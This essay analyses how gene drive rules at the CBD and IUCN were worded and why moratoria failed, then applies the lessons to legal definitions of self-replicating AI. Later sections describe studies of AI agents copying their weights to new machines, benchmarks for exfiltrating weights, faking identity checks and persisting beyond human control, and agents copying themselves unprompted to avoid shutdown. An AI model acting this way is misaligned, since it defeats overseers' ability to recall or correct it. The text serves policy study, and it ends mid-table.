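The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity took up gene drives through their work on synthetic biology, a loose name for the more ambitious kinds of genetic engineering. In 2014, in decision XII/24, they urged governments to approve field trials of organisms made by synthetic biology only after appropriate risk assessments. Neth Dano of the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation critical of the technology, said this was "not the moratorium many of us wanted" but a good step, according to the Third World Network, another critic.

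Synthetic biology had no settled definition. An expert group proposed an operational one, which the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity addressed in decision XIII/17 in 2016. It calls synthetic biology a "new dimension of modern biotechnology", in which scientific and engineering methods make genetic material, organisms and biological systems quicker and easier to understand, design, build or change.

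This definition is not suited to setting the scope of a restriction. It describes a field of work, so an official could not use it to decide whether a particular mosquito is covered. It also has no lower limit, and would appear to cover even software that compares genomes, since that makes genetic material easier to understand. The parties seem to have recognised the problem, because they did not adopt the definition as law. They acknowledged the group's work and considered the definition "useful as a starting point" for scientific and technical discussion. A broad definition does little harm there, but the call for precaution in decision XII/24 depends on the same undefined term.

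After ten years, it is still unclear which applications count as synthetic biology. Members of a Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) expert group reported that this lack of clarity had made it harder to analyse the latest developments in the field.

In Decision XIII/17, the parties noted two further doubts about the term "living modified organism", which the Protocol had defined sixteen years earlier, in 2000. Some organisms in early research might not meet that definition, and people might disagree about whether some results of synthetic biology are "living" at all. Artificial cells assembled from chemicals, for example, might carry out some functions of life without being able to copy their genetic material.

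The decision mentions gene drives in only one sentence, in which the parties reaffirmed the precautionary paragraph of decision XII/24 and noted that it "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing gene drives". The wording is weak because "notes" creates no obligation, "can" leaves the choice to each government, and the decision does not list which organisms "some" covers. If a gene drive mosquito is already a product of synthetic biology, the earlier decision covered it and the sentence adds nothing. Otherwise, it extends the precaution to organisms that nobody has identified. The sentence's value was mostly political, because it put gene drives on the agenda for the next meeting.

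### Decision 14/19, paragraph 11

The parties adopted decision 14/19 in Sharm El-Sheikh, Egypt, on 29 November 2018. In paragraph 11 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's text, they call on governments to apply a precautionary approach and to "only consider introducing" organisms containing engineered gene drives into the environment when the following conditions hold:

- Scientifically sound risk assessments of the particular case "have been carried out".
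- Measures are in place to avoid or minimise potential harm, "as appropriate".
- Somebody has "sought or obtained" consent, or approval and involvement, from any indigenous peoples and local communities that the release could affect, but only "where appropriate" and where national circumstances and law make this applicable.

The wording of the scope differs from that of 2016. It drops "some", so the paragraph covers every organism containing an engineered gene drive. It also drops "living modified", which avoids an argument over whether a given organism meets the Protocol's definition. It adds "engineered", which excludes gene drives that occur in nature. Because the test is whether an organism *contains* the drive, the paragraph covers a wild-born mosquito that inherited the element twenty generations after the release. A definition based on who made each animal would have been harder to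 apply to that mosquito, just as a law on AI models may be hard to apply to a derivative made by someone unconnected to the original developer.

The paragraph expressly applies to "experimental releases and research and development purposes", so a researcher cannot avoid the conditions by calling a release a trial, however small. The exception for small studies in decision X/33 might have allowed that. Work inside a laboratory falls under paragraph 12, which calls on governments to develop or apply measures against harm from organisms in contained use. The wording does not settle cases between the two, such as a large outdoor cage. Officials could reasonably call the cage containment because it has netting and guards, or the environment because it has real weather and soil.

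The conditions are looser than they appear. Only the one on risk assessment has no qualifying phrase, and it requires assessments but not a favourable result. A government could commission sound studies, learn that the risk is high, and still meet that condition. Decision V/5 is stricter here because the data must justify the field test. The measures against harm need only be appropriate, and the consent condition is so qualified that a government could decide it does not apply.

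Under the paragraph, a government may need the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities, but it does not have to ask neighbouring countries. The Protocol covers only intentional movements, so neither text does much to regulate the spread of a gene drive across borders.

The decision does not itself explain "a precautionary approach". A representative of the Third World Network pointed out that a footnote refers the reader to decision XIII/17, which reaffirms XII/24 and through it XI/11, and that these lead back to the Convention's preamble and its article on impact assessment (Saez, 2018, *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology*). The preamble says that where biodiversity faces a threat of significant loss, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against it. The references therefore lead to a definite meaning,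 but a reader needs four other documents to find it. Negotiators often prefer this method because they have already agreed on the earlier wording.

### Two readings of the same paragraph

Two very different accounts of the paragraph appeared within weeks. In *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives*, published on Legal Planet, Jesse Reynolds, a fellow in environmental law at the University of California, wrote that the parties had, at the urging of African states, rejected language resembling a moratorium. He described the remaining text as a call for caution, risk assessment, risk management and, where appropriate, the consent or involvement of local people.

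Jim Thomas of the ETC Group had wanted a moratorium but praised the decision. He said in a press release that it "puts controls on gene drives", and he told Saez that the consent condition may in practice create "a very high precautionary barrier". The reasoning is that a gene drive could spread over a large area and so might affect many communities. In a hypothetical case where 20 communities each have a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of one another, the chance that all of them agree is about 12%.

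Both sides accept that the parties did not adopt a moratorium; Guy Kastler of La Via Campesina, a peasants' movement, complained at the time that they had not. They disagree about how much the consent condition requires, and the wording favours Reynolds. Thomas's argument depends on every community having a veto, but "sought or obtained", read literally, would allow a government to ask, hear a refusal and proceed. The condition could still be a barrier in practice, since a government that released a gene drive over local people's objections would face a political backlash and might breach its own laws on indigenous rights.

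Reynolds' title overstates the opposite case. It is restrictive to tell governments to consider even an experimental release only under stated conditions, although the wording is soft and unenforceable.

Some later readings of decision 14/19 were looser than its text. CBD Alliance's *Target 17* (2022), a campaigners' position paper, claims that the decision calls for the consent of potentially affected peoples to be sought or obtained before the environmental release of "all new technologies", and that governments must discuss and obtain consent to gene drive organisms at the global level. But the conditions in paragraph 11 cover only engineered gene drives and include no global consent procedure. Vague qualifications may have helped the parties reach agreement in 2018, but they also allowed each side to interpret the rule in its own way.

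### What counts as a gene drive

Paragraph 11 depends on the term "gene drive", which the parties did not define and scientists used in several ways. Some meant a process, the biased inheritance of a gene. Others meant the genetic element that causes the bias, the organism that carries that element, or the resulting spread of the element through a population. *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), a report by the United States National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, used the term for the process, describing gene drives as "systems of biased inheritance". Paragraph 11 refers to organisms containing gene drives, which makes the most sense if the term means the genetic element, because it is odd to say that an organism contains a process.

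In *Standardizing the definition of gene drive* (2020), Luke Alphey, Andrea Crisanti and two other gene drive researchers proposed that the term should mean biased inheritance in which a genetic element becomes more common even if it somewhat reduces its carriers' fitness. They also accepted using the term for the element itself. The condition about fitness separates gene drive from ordinary natural selection, in which a gene spreads because it helps its carriers. Their definition covers both natural and synthetic elements, so a regulator who wants to cover only synthetic ones has to add a word such as "engineered".

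The word "engineered" makes paragraph 11 depend on the genetic element's origin rather than the danger of the release. Wild house mice, for example, carry a natural element called the *t* haplotype, which some males pass to over 90% of their young. If somebody bred such mice by ordinary methods and released them on an island that had none, the element could spread there in much the same way as an engineered one, but paragraph 11 would not apply. The drafters could defend this exclusion, because natural drives have long existed and a rule covering them would also cover ordinary wild animals.

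The mechanism is also harder to specify than the usual shorthand suggests. The shorthand, "an element that passes to more than half of offspring," fits homing drives but doesn't clearly fit *Medea*, an element first found in flour beetles. A mother with *Medea* puts a toxin into all her eggs, and only embryos that inherit the element can make the antidote. If she carries one copy and her mate carries none, half the embryos inherit it and the other half die. *Medea* therefore meets the definition if only surviving young are counted, because all of them carry it, but not if all embryos are counted, because only half do.

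Underdominance is a harder case, since no individual passes on the element to more than half of its young at any stage. It works by making animals with one copy less fit than animals with two copies or none. Let q be the element's share of chromosomes and s the loss of fitness in animals with one copy. With random mating, the share in the next generation is

q(1 − s(1 − q)) / (1 − 2sq(1 − q)).

If s is 0.5, a share of 60% rises to about 63% and a share of 40% falls to about 37%, so the element spreads only if it starts above half. Some scientists call this a gene drive because of the outcome, but a definition based on biased inheritance in each carrier would exclude it. The difference matters for a restriction because a small accidental release of such an element should die out, and authorities could reverse a large one by releasing enough ordinary animals to push the element's share below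 half.

A similar problem arises when a laboratory keeps the two parts of a split drive, the cutter gene and the element it copies, in separate strains. Neither strain drives on its own, but crossing them produces a drive in one generation. Under a strict reading of "containing", paragraph 11 does not cover either strain before the cross. A law that covers only complete AI agents likewise leaves out parts that are kept separate.

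Campaigners have defined gene drives by their purpose. The International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology's *Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016) describes them as genetic elements that copy themselves and are meant to "re-engineer or eradicate entire species", and GMWatch's *Four steps forward one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* (2016) calls them a "genetic extinction technology". GMWatch's phrase fits drives designed to wipe out a pest, but not one that leaves mosquitoes alive and makes them unable to carry malaria. The working group's wording is broader, but it would still exclude a self-limiting drive meant for a single valley. A legal definition based on purpose would also encourage developers to state a modest aim.

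Even a perfect definition of gene drive would not cover every technology that spreads on its own. According to the Third World Network, a later expert group under the Convention assessed engineered gene drives and self-spreading vaccines for wildlife as separate topics. Such a vaccine is a modified virus that passes from one animal to another, so vaccinating a few animals protects many. It raises the same worry about release as a gene drive, but in paragraph 11 the parties named only gene drives and did not define self-propagation itself. The Cartagena Protocol's much older and broader definition does cover these vaccines, because a modified virus is a living modified organism.

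### The 2024 guidance and the 2026 conference

Decision 14/19 also recognised that specific guidance on risk assessment might be useful, and the Protocol's parties took until 2024 to produce it. The guidance concerns "living modified organisms containing engineered gene drives". This wording restores the Protocol's term, "living modified organisms", and keeps the word "engineered", so an organism has to meet both descriptions to be covered.

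The guidance is voluntary. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, which supports the research, called it balanced in its *Outcome Statement* (2024) and praised it for considering risks and benefits case by case and allowing for the variety of gene drive technologies. The network describes the guidance as adopted, while Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops gene drive mosquitoes, reports more cautiously that the parties "welcomed with appreciation" the new material. Welcoming a document commits a government to less than adopting it, but the practical difference is small when the document is voluntary. Regulators can use the guidance to decide what to study before a release, but it does not require them to refuse one.

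The parties returned to the subject in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Their scientific advisory body had sent them a draft with many square brackets, marking wording not yet agreed. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), the draft of 1 August, left open whether the parties would adopt or take note of a plan to help countries build expertise, and even the word "voluntary" was in brackets. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* reports that delegates repeatedly defended case-by-case assessment, while disagreements continued over precaution and how to monitor new technologies. The Third World Network, which is much less friendly to synthetic biology than Target Malaria, agrees that the major differences were unresolved before Yerevan.

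The Convention on Biological Diversity's announcement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), reports that governments adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on the risk assessment of living modified organisms. *From agreement to action*, by CO-OP4CBD, a European project that supports scientific cooperation under the Convention, also lists decisions on synthetic biology and biosafety. The Convention's announcement mentions no moratorium, no definition of gene drive and no change to the 2018 conditions, so paragraph 11 probably remains the Convention's main wording on when governments may consider a release.

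## Calls for a gene drive moratorium and the wording that failed

In 2016, 2018 and 2025, campaigners asked international bodies to suspend gene drive work or releases, and lost each time. The first two attempts were at meetings of the Convention on Biological Diversity. The third was at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members are governments, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and Indigenous peoples' organisations, and it reportedly failed by a single vote. Most of the recorded objections were to how much the moratorium would stop, and few were that its coverage was unclear. Different wording might still have changed the 2025 result, because the margin was so small.

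### Cancún, 2016

The coalition that lobbied governments in Cancún, Mexico, in December 2016 wanted to stop laboratory research as well as field trials. Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting* names Friends of the Earth and the International Center for Technology Assessment as members. The coalition argued that the work should not continue until safeguards and international rules were in place, because an accidental release could be too damaging. This worry is reasonable because gene drives are built to spread.

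Andrea Crisanti of Imperial College London was developing a gene drive that makes female malaria mosquitoes infertile. He feared that a moratorium would scare away funders and prevent the field trials his project hoped to begin as early as 2024. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought a moratorium would also hold back efforts to control gene drives. Scientists were using laboratory worms to test drives that would spread only within a limited area, and governments needed results like these to decide whether to go further. Kevin Esvelt, a gene drive researcher at MIT, also opposed the moratorium but wanted more openness, such as through a mandatory registry of gene drive work.

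Oye mainly objects to the ban on laboratory research. If the coalition had asked only for a ban on releases, the worm experiments could have continued, though Crisanti would still have objected.

Some countries supported a moratorium, but the parties agreed only to urge caution. Calestous Juma, a former head of the Convention's secretariat, took this to mean that governments wanted to know more before deciding. None of the objections reported in Scientific American was about the meaning of "gene drive".

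### Sharm El-Sheikh, 2018

By the next meeting, in Egypt in November 2018, the main proposal no longer covered laboratory work. A draft from the Convention's scientific advisory body included disputed wording, in square brackets, under which governments would refrain from releasing organisms with engineered gene drives, even for experiments. Campaigners such as the ETC Group wanted a moratorium, and gene drive researchers opposed one. According to Jesse Reynolds, African states got the stronger wording rejected.

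The parties replaced the request to refrain with the conditions in decision 14/19, but they kept the phrase "organisms containing engineered gene drives". Their agreement on this phrase suggests that the definition was not the main obstacle to a ban. It could still have been, because a government may accept a loose term in a recommendation but reject it in a ban.

A ban was also unlikely because the Convention in practice decides by consensus, so a few determined governments could block it whatever its wording. They could also have blocked a text that approved of releases.

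### How the text of Motion 133 changed

POLLINIS, a French organisation that protects bees, sponsored the proposal at IUCN, Motion 133, with co-sponsors from Canada, Germany, Switzerland, Pakistan, Benin and the Amazon basin. In an explanatory memorandum published in IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), the sponsors argued that gene drives and self-spreading vaccines spread genetic changes "with no way to reverse or recall them". They accepted that case-by-case assessment can be valuable but thought it inadequate for wild ecosystems, because scientists know too little to predict the effects and nobody can retrieve the organisms afterwards.

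That argument concerns technologies that spread and are hard to recall, but the motion covered much more. Early versions applied to synthetic biology that involved genetically modified wild organisms or created novel genetic elements in natural ecosystems. Negotiating groups produced five more drafts between 8 and 14 October 2025, and the final text is dated 15 October, the day of the vote.

The final text, as IUCN published it, asks members to consider releasing only those products of synthetic biology that avoid "genetically modified wild organisms capable of replication and transmission in natural ecosystems" and the dispersal of certain nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) to silence genes. It gives gene drive organisms and modified microbial communities as examples of such organisms. The gene-silencing part would cover a spray of RNA that kills a crop pest by switching off one of its genes. The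 table compares literal readings of the two versions.

| What somebody releases | Early wording | Final wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquito with a self-sustaining gene drive | Covered | Covered |
| Fertile modified mosquito without a gene drive | Covered | Covered |
| Sterile modified mosquito | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Modified chestnut tree that resists a fungal disease | Covered | Covered |
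| RNA spray that silences a gene in a pest | Unclear | Covered |
| Modified virus that spreads a vaccine among wild animals | Probably covered | Covered |

Every fertile organism replicates and passes on its genes, so the phrase "capable of replication and transmission" does not work as a test for self-propagation. It covers both a chestnut tree, whose added gene passes to half its seedlings, and a mosquito whose gene drive could take over a population. In practice, the new wording excludes little more than sterile organisms. The clause on nucleic acids widens the scope further to include sprays that cannot copy themselves and usually break down quickly.

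The word "wild" is also difficult to apply. A footnote cites a definition by IPBES, an intergovernmental scientific panel on biodiversity, which roughly covers populations that people have not domesticated and that can survive without human help. Malaria mosquitoes clearly qualify. It is unclear whether honeybees do, because beekeepers have bred them for centuries but swarms also live on their own. The motion may therefore not cover honeybees, even though it came from a bee charity.

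Compromises left contradictions in the final text. The preamble says that existing instruments such as the Cartagena Protocol "already provide a framework" for assessing and managing risks. The next paragraph supports further research only if it involves no release until there are robust frameworks for assessing the risks of this particular use. The main clause instead keeps the restriction in place until the IUCN Congress votes otherwise. The Congress normally meets every four years, so even with convincing evidence of safety, a vote might not have come until 2029.

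The final text was more permissive about research than the 2016 proposal. It supports continued contained research, including on vaccines, and excludes only the release of vaccines meant to spread between wild animals. Compared with 2016, campaigners wanted to stop fewer activities, but in a much wider range of organisms.

### How Motion 87 passed and Motion 133 lost

Members voted first on a rival text, Motion 87, which adopted an IUCN policy on synthetic biology. Nyingi, Bertram and colleagues (2025) report in *IUCN World Conservation Congress Highlights* that negotiators had discussed reconciling the two motions but decided to keep them separate. On 14 October, Germany asked to postpone Motion 87 until members could see the text of Motion 133. The chair ruled against this, and a majority upheld the ruling after some members challenged it. Members then rejected an amendment to the preamble,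 accepted another to the second operative paragraph and approved Motion 87.

Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) reports 88% support for Motion 87, the IUCN policy on synthetic biology. Revive & Restore funds work on biotechnology for conservation and opposed the moratorium. The policy requires case-by-case decisions, and IUCN (2025) says it should not be read as supporting or opposing synthetic biology. Supporters of the technology still welcomed the result. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports that the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research called it a vote of confidence in scientific collaboration.

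Motion 87 also used some of the campaigners' wording. Paragraph 6 of the adopted resolution, published by IUCN (2025), calls for "additional precautionary safeguards" on releases of genetically modified wild organisms and releases that would modify microbial communities or create novel genetic elements. Members thus accepted much of the early scope of Motion 133 when the text called for extra safeguards.

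The debate on Motion 133 the next day began with an objection from Minderoo, an Australian foundation, that the motion conflicted with IUCN's statutes because it contradicted decision 14/19, according to IISD's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). Members from Germany, Benin, Canada and Switzerland disputed this. Minderoo's argument was weak, because decision 14/19 sets conditions for considering a release but does not oblige any country to allow one. After a long debate, members narrowly voted to end discussion, then approved five amendments and narrowly rejected the motion.

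The rejected text was almost certainly the version containing "capable of replication and transmission". The final text has five passages in square brackets, the same number as the amendments. One changes the title from "Moratorium" to "Precautionary deferment". Another removes a claim that genetic engineering of wild species is incompatible with conservation values and instead acknowledges that people disagree. All five are in the title and preamble, so a late change to the scope is unlikely. It is still possible, because IISD reports that the amendments also revised substantive paragraphs.

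IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) lists the motion as "not approved". The one-vote margin comes from press and campaign accounts, including GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025) and Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology*. Neither gives the count in each voting house. IUCN's rules separate the votes of governments and their agencies (Category A) from those of NGOs and Indigenous organisations (Categories B and C), and require a majority in both houses (IUCN, 2025). A motion could therefore win easily in one house and still fail by one vote in the other.

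The argument continued after the defeat. A year later Nature Canada, one of the co-sponsors, published a report on the case for and against genetic engineering in conservation. *Should Conservationists Play God?* (VanTorre, 2026) introduces the report.

### Whether the definition was to blame

When a motion fails by one vote, anything that changed one member's mind may have decided the result, so several explanations can be true at once. Members also did not have to give reasons. It is more useful to ask which considerations probably influenced many votes.

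There is little evidence that vague wording defeated Motion 133. Motion 87 relies on the Convention's very broad definition of synthetic biology, and it passed easily. In 2004, IUCN members adopted a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms, and that moratorium was even wider in scope than Motion 133. Both votes show that members will accept a loose or sweeping definition, at least if the policy is mild or, as in 2004, fewer conservationists hope to use the technology.

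The motion's breadth is a more convincing explanation for its failure. Susan Lieberman of the Wildlife Conservation Society, who voted against it, told Truthdig that a "blanket pause" would rule out tools that could protect both people and wildlife. Before the vote, *Should genetically modified wildlife be banned?* (Lenharo, 2025) reported that some researchers considered an outright ban too restrictive. Scientists hope to use gene editing to help corals survive warmer oceans and trees resist disease, according to Michigan Public's *Scientists are modifying wildlife DNA. Should these species be released into nature?* (2025). A moratorium only on self-sustaining gene drives would not have covered those projects.

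The two votes suggest that many members were open to a compromise. Motion 133 fell one vote short in one house, so about half the votes there must have been in favour. Motion 87 had 88% support in the same house. If the same members voted on both motions, at least 38% supported both. These members wanted case-by-case decisions as a general policy and also a pause on use in the wild. Some opponents of the pause might have supported a narrower one.

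But a narrower motion could also have lost supporters, because people who object to any engineering of wild species have less reason to support a motion that allows most of it. The IUCN French Committee's *Support for motion 133* (2025) reports that an ethics group of IUCN's French members backed the moratorium as a way for IUCN to stay true to its founding values. Joann Sy, a scientific adviser to POLLINIS, told Truthdig that accepting genetic engineering as a normal part of managing wild ecosystems would change "the ethos of conservation".

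Consensus rules may explain the 2016 and 2018 results but not the 2025 one, because IUCN decides by majority vote. Its members are willing to support a moratorium in other fields. Eco-Business' *Deep-sea mining receives a resounding rejection from conservation authorities* reports that governments and agencies voted 81 to 18 for a moratorium on deep-sea mining, and NGOs and other civil society groups voted 577 to 32 for it. Many conservationists think genetic engineering might help wildlife, which few believe of seabed mining.

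African governments' interest in malaria control is a strong explanation for the 2018 outcome, and Reynolds' account directly supports it. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, about 95% of them in Africa. The evidence from 2025 is more mixed. Two of the motion's co-sponsors were from Benin. In August of that year, a non-profit released 16,000 genetically modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso as part of anti-malaria work, and the authorities shut the project down a week later, according to Grist. The mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive, but the shutdown shows that a government may refuse modified mosquitoes even where malaria is common.

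Campaigners for the moratorium blame its defeat on money and lobbying. GMWatch reports that Malick Shahbaz Ahmed of the Sungi Development Foundation, a Pakistani co-sponsor of the motion, said it was alarming that "a few well-resourced technology developers" had shaped IUCN's agenda. Revive & Restore, which opposed the motion, confirms that there was a campaign. It describes its own side as "united and strong" in trying to make every voting delegate understand the stakes, and attributes the motion to "a small group of anti-GMO activists".

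Each side describes the other unfairly. Dozens of NGOs lobbied for the moratorium, and more than 100 scientists and other experts signed each side's open letter. The opposition also included conservation groups with no technology to sell. By GMWatch's own count, 17 of the 19 British members that voted on Motion 87 supported it, including the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and WWF's British branch.

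The funding offers no simple explanation either. According to IUCN, Germany's environment ministry and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation paid for the development of its policy, yet Germany was the member that asked to delay the vote on it. In a press release published by the Third World Network, POLLINIS says it is funded only by individual donations. For the earlier attempts, there is firmer evidence of an organised effort to influence the talks. In 2017 campaigners published emails showing that a communications firm with money from the Gates Foundation had coordinated researchers' contributions to an online forum of the Convention. The emails do not show that this changed the outcome.

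The order of the votes may also have mattered. When members considered Motion 133, they had already adopted a policy and called for extra safeguards on similar releases, so an undecided member could reasonably have thought that IUCN had dealt with the problem. Truthdig reports the votes in the opposite order, which hides this possibility.

### What carries over to AI

Drafters of AI law should be careful about borrowing the phrase "capable of replication and transmission". Anyone can copy a model's weights and send them to someone else, so the phrase could cover every model. In biology the organism does the copying, so Motion 133 did not need to specify who does it. A definition for AI must specify that the system itself makes the copy.

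Broad wording is likely to cause the same trouble for AI restrictions. Hospitals, researchers and small companies would oppose a restriction that covered all open-weight models. Some of them might support a restriction on agents that spread by themselves, much as some opponents of Motion 133 might have accepted a pause on gene drives alone. Legislators who want both restrictions could put them in separate clauses and vote on each.

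Motion 133 would have kept the gene drive moratorium in place until a majority voted to lift it, whatever the evidence showed. For an AI system that nobody can recall, continuing a pause by default is safer, but developers should know what evidence would justify lifting it.

Identifying the covered technology is harder for AI than for gene drives. A laboratory that knows the sequence of an engineered gene drive can test a captured mosquito for it. The test still works many generations after release unless mutations have changed the sequence, and the drive normally works the same way in each carrier. A small genetic edit can be harder to recognise because it may look like a natural mutation.

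An investigator can also match an exact copy of a model file to the original, but fine-tuning changes the file. Even with an unchanged file, the investigator cannot tell from the file alone what the system can do, because that also depends on the software around it. A sample of an AI system would therefore have to include that software and a record of its permissions, and a test result could be out of date as soon as somebody added a tool.

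Gene drive negotiators could also build on the Cartagena Protocol, which 173 countries have joined. But existing biosafety rules did not always help campaigners. Minderoo used a decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity to argue that IUCN could not ask for more. AI has no treaty that classifies systems by their ability to spread. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. AI legislators would need to write the definition and decide who applies it, which tests they use and whether other countries recognise the results.

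An AI agent could also spread much faster than a gene drive. The gene drive in the earlier calculation reaches about 99% of chromosomes in ten generations, or roughly a year for a malaria mosquito. An agent that needs two hours to make and start each new copy could complete ten rounds of copying in 20 hours, before any international body could meet to consider a moratorium.

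## Defining the class by what a system can do

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, is small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) built an agent on the model and told it to copy itself to a new machine. The agent succeeded in three of ten attempts. The model falls far below the computing thresholds in SB 1047 and S. 2938, so a law meant to cover it would have to define its scope by what a system can do.

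A drafter who defines the covered systems by capability has to name the capability, say what counts as a copy, decide how much a person may help, and set a test with a pass mark. Researchers who measure self-replication have made these decisions differently, so a system that counts as self-replicating in one test may not count in another.

### Naming the capability

Pan's team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, set a fairly low standard for self-replication. It tested 32 models, each with the same agent software and access to a command line. The team gave the agent login details for obtaining a new container (a lightweight virtual machine) and one instruction, to replicate itself there as a running instance. The agent had to work out for itself how to log in, move its weights and software across, install whatever was missing and start both the model and the agent software. The researchers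 had deliberately left some necessary packages off the list.

Eleven of the 32 systems replicated themselves at least once in ten trials, although a later passage of the paper gives the number as nine. The best two, built on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded seven times. A ban on any AI "capable of self-replication" would have covered ordinary open-weight models that people around the world had already downloaded.

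Yet the agents had not escaped from anything. Both containers were on one physical server, nobody was guarding the weights, and the new machine cost the agent nothing. UK AISI's *RepliBench*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, concerns the harder task of replicating across the internet without anyone's cooperation. It divides that ability into four domains:

- obtaining the model's weights from a controlled computer
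- installing a working copy on new computers
- acquiring the money or computing power to run it
- persisting, which means keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for a long time

The abstract of *RepliBench* lists 86 tasks in 20 families, while the institute's web page gives both 65 and 86 as the number of tasks. In one family, the agent has to open an Amazon cloud account and complete the email and text message checks. In another, it has to fake a selfie and a matching identity card.

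A law could cover only systems that have every ability needed to spread on their own, or any system that has at least one of those abilities. Requiring all of them may bring a system under the law too late, while requiring only one would cover every agent that can open a cloud account, which is an ordinary office task.

The difficulty of the first domain also depends on whether the developer releases the model's weights. An agent built on a closed model has to get past the developer's security to obtain them, whereas an agent built on an open-weight model can download them. A model that lacks the full capability could therefore gain it when its developer publishes the weights. The definition should refer to what a system can do in the setting where people will use it.

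*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale instead of a single threshold. Replication level 0 is copying a file within one folder, level 2 is copying to a neighbouring container, level 3 is copying to a remote machine, and level 4 is spreading across a network. Level 5 involves managing copies on many systems. A separate scale, also from 0 to 5, measures how hard a copy is to remove. A statute could require notification at level 2 and impose a ban at level 4. But the SOCK tasks stop at level 2 on both scales, so a regulator could not use them to show that a system had reached level 4.

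### What counts as a copy of "itself"

A copy of ordinary software is an identical file, but a copy of an AI agent may share the original's weights, its function or its instructions without sharing all three.

| What the agent starts on another computer | Same weights | Same function | Same instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own weights and software, with its current task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its own weights, compressed to fit a smaller machine | Not exactly | Nearly | Yes |
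| Its own weights and software, waiting for orders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another open-weight model, with the agent's software and task | No | Depends on the model | Yes |
| Its software alone, sending requests to the same hosted model | No new copy | While the provider allows it | Yes |

A definition based on identical weights is the easiest to apply but easy to avoid, because compressing the weights changes the file and leaves most of the model's ability intact.

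Pan and colleagues defined a successful copy by its function. Their agent had to create "a running, separated copy of itself, which has the same functionality". "Running" excludes a backup file on a disk, and "separated" means that the copy survives if the original stops. Their test was weaker than this definition. They checked that both programs were running on the new machine and that the copy responded to a greeting. A copy could pass this test without being able to do everything the original can, including making another copy.

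UK AISI's "Recursive Replication" task comes closer to testing the property a drafter cares about. The agent must set up copies of itself across a network of machines, and the test then checks whether a copy can do the same. An agent that passes is self-propagating, at least on that network. An agent is much less dangerous if its copies cannot copy themselves, because removing the original stops the spread.

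The third possibility, copying the instructions, has become more important. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that AI agents had replicated onto other computers. The frontier models it tested copied another model's weights instead of their own, so they did not replicate themselves under a definition that requires the same weights. But the owner of an affected computer would see little difference if the new agent continued the old one's task.

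According to Pan and colleagues at Fudan University, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tested whether their models could install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Pan and colleagues consider this less dangerous than true self-replication because the installed model could not replicate. That was reasonable for Mistral-7B, but their own results weaken it as a general rule. If a 14-billion-parameter model can copy itself when told to, a stronger model that installs it on a stranger's computer may start a chain of further copies.

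Agents built on hosted models are another difficult case. The Fudan team left them out because the developer can stop the original and all its copies by switching off the server. Raizada and colleagues included them, counting a copy of the agent's own code or program file, and so could test GPT-5 and several Claude models. Excluding these agents suits a restriction on systems that are hard to recall, as long as the provider can tell which requests come from the agent. It no longer makes sense if the agent spreads its requests over hundreds of stolen accounts, or can switch to an open-weight model when the provider cuts it off.

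A statute could avoid comparing the copy with the original by defining a copy as any separate, running system that the agent starts and that can itself start further copies. That wording covers compressed weights and a chain in which each model differs from the last, and it excludes a backup file. But someone would have to test the copy as well as the original, and the definition might also cover a research agent that trains a new and capable model, which few people would call replication.

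### How much human help a definition should allow

Each test began with a person giving the agent a task. Pan and colleagues use "no human intervention" to mean that nobody helped after the instruction. A drafter should accept that meaning. A person has to launch a computer worm too, and if the law excluded agents that copy themselves on request, a criminal could avoid it by typing the request.

The Fudan team also reports cases of agents copying themselves without being asked. An agent working on an unrelated task learned from its surroundings that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself to another machine. This is evidence about what the agent tends to do, which is separate from what it can do. A capability-based definition covers agents that copy themselves only when told to, as well as those that do so unprompted. That is sensible for open-weight models, because people other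 than the developer will choose the instructions.

Systems that need some human help are harder to classify. In 2025, models consistently failed UK AISI's simulation of the identity checks that banks require, and the institute concluded that they would struggle to use ordinary financial services without human help. An agent with some money could pay a stranger to pass the check. If the statute covered only systems that operate without any human help, hiring that stranger would exempt the agent.

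A better condition is that new copies are made without a person approving each one. The stranger's errand would then not affect whether the system is covered. A system would fall outside the class if an engineer approved every installation. Approval can become a formality, so the drafter might also require that the person know what the copy is and where it will run.

Even this wording is a little too broad. Cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a hosted model when demand rises, without anyone approving each one. The word "itself" normally excludes this, because the scaling software is separate from the model. It less clearly excludes an AI agent that manages a company's servers and decides to run more copies of the model it is built on.

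### What the tests found, and when

| Test | Date | What the agent had to copy | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | March 2025 | Its own weights and software | 10 per system | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once |
| *RepliBench* | April 2025 | Weights and software, in some tasks | Scored over 10 attempts | Best model scored above 50% in 15 of 20 task families |
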